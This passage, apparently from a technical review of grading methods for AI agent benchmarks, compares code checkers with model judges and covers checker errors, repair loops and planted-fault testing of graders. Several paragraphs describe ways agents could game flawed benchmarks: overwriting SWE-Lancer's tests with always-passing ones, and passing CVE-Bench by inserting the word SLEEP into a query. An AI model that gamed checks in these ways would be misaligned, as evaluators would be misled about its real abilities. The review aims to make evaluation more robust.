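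VAmoS Energy also shows that a model can miss failures when it lacks evidence. Its simulated caller is a model that receives what the agent says but not its tool calls. The caller counted its goal as met on 2,072 calls, but the judge with access to the tool results failed 54.2% of those.

Even that judge worked from an incomplete log rather than from the accounts themselves. Meyer and colleagues audited 228 of its verdicts, using records from the billing and loan systems as extra evidence. They found no errors among 72 calls chosen to cover passes and failures for 12 of the agents. Among the other 156, most of which they already suspected, they found 45 errors, 44 of which were good calls that the judge had marked as failures. Some errors occurred because tool results were missing from the log or appeared before the tool calls that produced them, which splitting the verdict more finely would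 not have fixed.

### Which cause explains which result

Five comparisons changed at least one of the three possible causes of better grading:

| Comparison | Splitting into items | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against a judge on desktop tasks (Wei and colleagues) | Same | Different | Different |
| Prose assertions against explicit checks (Meyer and colleagues) | Different | Different | Same |
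| Code against a judge on explicit checks (Meyer and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different |
| One item per call against several (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*) | Partly different | Same | Same |
| A judge with and without access to the environment (Shi and colleagues) | Same | Different | Same |

The benefit of seeing the state has the clearest support, since *AJ-Bench* isolates it reasonably well and finds a large gain with both models. Differences in access to the state probably also explain much of the gap on OpenComputer, where both published examples of judge errors involve evidence that a screenshot didn't show.

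The evidence for splitting is more limited. RuVerBench isolates the effect of asking about items separately and finds that it matters for long records. None of these studies compares a single holistic verdict with separate items with the model and evidence held fixed. Gaia2's validation used the same model on both sides, but its verifier also moved counting, matching and ordering into code. FormalJudge's comparison also changed the excerpts that the judge read.

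The evidence is weakest that using code to decide improves accuracy on its own. When Meyer and colleagues gave code and a model the same narrow question and the same excerpt, the two almost always agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. If that holds elsewhere, an evaluator who has already written precise checks and collected the right evidence would gain little accuracy overall by replacing the model with code. The gain would come on checks of logged actions, where the code made no known errors. Code would also be cheaper and more repeatable.

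None of these studies measured repeatability for both designs. Across the three regradings in *MM-ToolSandBox*, two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, though a stable success rate can hide changes in individual verdicts. In *AJ-Bench*, the spread of GPT-5 mini's overall score across three gradings rose from 0.9 points without access to 1.7 with it, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.5 to 1.4. Three gradings are too few to be sure, but a judge that chooses what to inspect would plausibly vary more than one that always reads the same record.

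Running the code repeatedly would be most informative for OpenComputer. Its checks query live applications in a simulated desktop, so a slow program or an unfinished save could change the result.

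## Errors in the checks and how they are found and repaired

A mistake in a checker usually affects every run in the same way. If the checker rejects every correct run in 5 of a benchmark's 50 tasks, a perfect agent scores 90%, and repeating the runs or the grading doesn't change that. A judge model that wrongly failed a random 10% of good runs would produce the same average, but a majority vote over several gradings would recover most of the lost points. But one correction to the checker fixes every later grade, and an evaluator who has saved the final states can regrade the old runs too.

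### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in the refund task | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected value | The checker still deducts a 10% fee after the shop has raised it to 15% | Fails correct runs and passes runs with the same mistake |
| Missing condition | No condition covers the customer's other orders | Passes bad runs |
| Over-strict match | The checker accepts the return reason "unwanted" but not "no longer wanted" | Fails good runs |
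| Wrong place read | The shop moves its refunds to a new table and the checker queries the old one | Fails good runs, or misses a forbidden refund |
| Stale, lost or misleading log entry | The log omits an eligibility check that the agent made | Either |

Evaluators tend to notice a check that fails every correct run, because no agent ever passes the task. A check that is missing a condition causes only false passes, which look like success, so evaluators have little reason to investigate.

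*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* assessed ten widely used benchmarks and documented several of these errors. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, includes browser tasks on live websites, and many of its checks find a page element by its place or label in the page's code. Later changes to the websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. The paper estimates that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the estimate can be right only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

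KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but never the inputs' shape or layout in memory, so code that worked for only one shape could pass. This inflated the share of solutions marked correct by about 31 percentage points.

CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites, had an error of similar size. In one attack, the agent makes the site's database pause with a SLEEP command and measures the delay. The checker searched the database log for the word SLEEP, which can appear there even if the command never runs. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 points.

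Logs can also lose entries, as the audit of VAmoS Energy found. The grader in that case was a judge model, but code reading the same log would have had the same problem.

Even a correct check is unreliable if the agent can edit it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a disk that the agent could write to. The password prevented reading but not overwriting, so an agent could have scored 100% by replacing every test with one that always passes.

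### The answer keys of τ-bench

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench* and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. These are the tasks in which the agent should refuse a request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the agent that does nothing.

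The checks for these tasks don't test whether the agent understood the request and refused it. A rubric could require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the change is impossible. Benchmark developers can also publish the idle agent's score next to the others. An agent that refuses for the right reason also passes these tasks, so real agents' scores were not necessarily too high by the full 38%.

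In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and found many wrong answer keys. One airline key required a $150 certificate for a delayed passenger. The policy allows a certificate only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither. A retail key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the policy also forbids. Others were too strict, such as a key that accepted only a booking with no checked bags when one with three free bags was equally valid.

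Three airline keys originally listed no actions, although the corrected versions require the agent to cancel a reservation, move a set of flights or book a new ticket. Under the original keys, an agent that did the job would not have matched the expected database, but an idle agent would have. Correcting a key can also turn a task into one that an idle agent passes. For example, removing the $150 certificate from one key made an unchanged database the right outcome for that task.

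Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. The retail keys may have been better because Yao and colleagues had already inspected the retail tasks that had low success rates. This inspection finds checks that fail good runs, but it can easily miss checks that pass bad ones.

The corrections changed the ranking of agents as well as their scores. These are averages over three runs:

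| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks, gaining 33.6 points. Not all of that gain comes from better answer keys, because Cuadron and colleagues also clarified the simulated customers' instructions. They had judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", although the answer key accepted only one of them.

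Princeton University's leaderboard instead removed the faulty tasks. Its *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks. This avoids guessing what a faulty task was meant to test, but each remaining task is worth nearly 4 points, so scores are noisier.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released *τ³-Bench*, with corrected expected actions and tighter criteria. It credits many of the fixes to audits by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic. *tau3 bench*, a documentation page for the separate evaluation tool EvalScope, reports more than 75 fixes. Sierra doesn't mention in its release announcement whether an idle agent still passes the tasks that call for a refusal.

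### OpenComputer's repair loop

Reviewing every check by hand is slow, so Wei and colleagues use a model to decide which OpenComputer checks need attention. The procedure starts after an application's checking code has passed its own tests:

1. The system generates about 15 fairly easy tasks for the application, and a strong agent attempts them. The recorded run and the final state then stay fixed.
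2. A judge model inspects the run and the final state, and decides each criterion.
3. The checking code grades the same final state.
4. A comparison step finds the criteria on which they disagree and attributes each disagreement to the checker or to a failure by the agent.
5. If the checker was at fault, the system edits the checking code or its documentation and grades the saved state again. It may try three times.

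This is how the system found the darktable checker's query to the wrong database file. After the repair, the checker passed all ten criteria.

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on 450 calibration runs. The checker and the judge disagreed in 159 runs, and the comparison step attributed 76 of these disagreements to checker errors. The system repaired 68 of the 76 errors, 47 on the first attempt. The checker was therefore wrong in at least 17% of runs on easy tasks, even though its code had passed unit tests and tests on the live application.

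Debugging raised the checker's agreement with human graders from 85.2% to 94.1% on the 120 tasks they had graded. Before debugging, the checker led the judge model by six points, or about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Most of its final advantage therefore came from debugging.

The loop compares the checker's results with a model judge's verdicts, which are often wrong. In the 83 disagreements not blamed on the checker, the agent had failed, so the judge had presumably missed the failure. A weaker grader can still help improve a stronger one, because their disagreements show where to look for errors. The system could rewrite a correct check to match a mistaken verdict, but the comparison with people suggests that this didn't happen often, since such repairs would have lowered the checker's agreement with them.

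Errors that the checker and the judge share go undetected. Both use the same list of criteria, so neither can detect a requirement that the list leaves out. The loop also isn't allowed to change a task's goal or expected outcome, so it can't correct a wrong expected value. It is best suited to finding code that reads from the wrong place or interprets a value too strictly, and it finds these errors only if a run triggers them. FormalJudge's faulty hotel rule, for example, would cause a disagreement only if an agent booked a late check-in.

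### Faults planted in correct runs

An evaluator can look for missing conditions by adding a known fault to a correct run and testing whether the grader detects it. Software engineers have long used this method, called mutation testing, to check their tests. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies it to graders of agents.

The setting is a simulated support desk that handles refunds. Its refund tool issues refunds even if no one has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. A fixed script handles each case correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, refunding or escalating the case, and replying. To plant a fault, another program edits the script's actions at one step and runs the edited version from the start, so the record contains results the tools actually returned. The label on each run is exact because it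 comes from the fault the program planted.

The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Mohammadi compared several graders on it:

- Eight rules in code check the order of some steps, the refund amount, the customer's identity and whether the values passed to tools appeared earlier in the run.
- Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters ("14B") checks every step of the trajectory against a written procedure.
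- The same 14B model reads only the request and the final reply.
- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters ("8B") also checks every step.

The table shows how many runs each grader flagged as faulty:

| Planted fault | Final state still right | Eight rules | 14B, every step | 14B, reply only | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | 0 | 50 | 17 | 50 |
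| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | 50 | 50 | 17 | 47 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | In half | 50 | 50 | 37 | 50 |
| Ignores the authorized refund amount | No | 50 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| Stops before finishing | No | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0 | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| All 300 faulty runs | | 200 | 257 | 184 | 297 |
| 100 clean runs | | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

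In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the refund or escalation was still correct, so these are silent faults. A check of the final state alone would miss all 175. The eight rules caught 75 of them (43%), and the 14B model checking every step caught 134 (77%).

The rules caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two, for a recall of 0.667, because no rule required the agent to read the policy or examined the reply's text. The 14B model's recall was 0.857, and like the rules it raised no false alarms. It caught 57 more faults than the rules did, and 50 of those were missing policy lookups. Its advantage therefore came mostly from applying a written requirement that no rule covered.

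The 14B model rarely checked whether the reply was true, although its instructions required this. Each invented promise was one of four fixed sentences. The model flagged the sentence about an apology voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply ended by claiming that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription. The record contained no mention of a subscription, but the model approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

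Even with no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only 55% of the flagged runs would have a real fault.

### Paired discrimination

The 8B model has the highest recall in the table, 99%, but only because it flags almost everything, including every clean run. Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, exposes this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run from which it was made:

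Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

A grader that flags every faulty run and no clean ones has a Δ of 1. One that flags both equally often has a Δ of 0, whatever its recall. Mohammadi calculated Δ from the 251 faulty runs whose clean originals were also in the test set:

| Grader | Recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 0.667 | +0.602 |
| 14B, every step | 0.857 | +0.829 |
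| 14B, reply only | 0.613 | +0.163 |
| 8B, every step | 0.990 | −0.012 |

The model that read only the reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, because it received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. Its Δ was zero for all four kinds of such fault, and its recall on them reflected only how often it flagged each kind of case, faulty or not. For example, it flagged 38 of the 50 runs in which the agent ignored the authorized amount, but it also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

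In a further test, Mohammadi gave the 14B model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when the model was told to check each step, so the model needed both the steps and the instruction to check them.

Planted faults are probably easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi also had the 14B model run the support desk itself for 60 cases. The rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. When the same model checked every step, it flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. Several of the runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved, whereas the planted stops always ended with a promise to get back to the customer.

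### A rule that copied the script

To catch the missing policy lookup, Mohammadi added a ninth rule that requires the script's full sequence of steps. The rule caught all 50 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. With it, code would have caught 250 of the 300 faults, nearly as many as the 14B model.

The ninth rule did much worse on the runs in which the model acted as the agent, flagging 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. The agent escalated the case more than once in 25 of the flagged runs, escalated without an eligibility check in 17, and looked up the customer twice in 2. Some runs are in more than one of these groups.

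The clean runs couldn't have revealed the problem, because the same script produced all of them, and a rule that requires exactly that script's steps will always pass them. To test for over-strict rules, an evaluator needs correct runs that differ from one another, ideally from several agents.

Some of the 27 flags may be correct. A looser version of the rule, which allows extra steps, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The written procedure requires that check before any money moves, and an escalation moves no money. But the procedure also reserves escalation for customers who are not eligible, which an agent can't always know without checking. To tell whether the rule or the agent was wrong, someone must first decide whether the procedure requires an eligibility check before an escalation.

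### What to store so that others can reproduce a grade

A grade that depends on a model can change even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. In October 2026, Mohammadi repeated the reply-only grading from August with temperature zero and the same random seed, on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Only 289 of the 400 verdicts stayed the same. The output format also differed slightly, but a further rerun showed that this changed no verdicts. In the step-by-step grading, 392 of 400 verdicts stayed the same.

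The evaluator should therefore save the model's answers as well as its settings. Mohammadi published all the trajectories and raw verdicts, so anyone can recalculate the results without running a model. For a grade that combines a parser with a checker, the record should contain:

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Snapshots of the state before and after the run | A corrected checker can grade the same result again |
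| The trajectory, with full tool results and times | Order conditions depend on it, and a better parser can reread it |
| The exact version of the rubric | A small change in wording can change a verdict |
| The checker's code, and the versions of the applications it reads | An update can move the data, as in darktable |
| The parser's model version, prompt, output format, temperature, seed and serving software | Each of these can change what the parser extracts |
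| The parser's raw output | Code can recompute the verdict without calling the model |

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, developed a method called RULERS that fixes the rubric in this way. They use it to grade essays, summaries and other short texts. A language model first converts a human-written rubric into a bundle:

*B* = (*T*, *C*, *S*, *E*, *h*)

*T* is the set of qualities to assess, *C* is a checklist, *S* is the descriptions of each score level, and *E* is the rules for evidence. *h* is a hash of the other parts, so any later edit is detectable. Every text in the task then gets the same bundle. Converting the rubric can give a different checklist each time, so an evaluator who saved only the original rubric could not reliably recreate the checklist that produced the scores.

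For each checklist item, the judge model returns 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. Code divides the text into units such as sentences and checks the citation against them, using a rule that depends on the item type. A final step uses 200 texts with human scores to convert the judge's results to the human scale. This conversion should also be recorded because it changes the scores.

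Hong and colleagues also tested RULERS without some of its parts, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the judge reinterpreted the original rubric for each text, agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a version of kappa. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05. Given the published standard errors, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but agreement fell in every comparison.

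Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed rubric keeps its faults. If the original is vague or incomplete, the bundle may apply the same flaw to every text. The version record at least shows which scores the flaw affected.

If only the checker was wrong, an evaluator can correct those scores by regrading the saved states with a new version of the checker. If the task's instructions also changed, as in the corrected *τ-bench*, the agents have to attempt the tasks again, because the old runs were based on different instructions.
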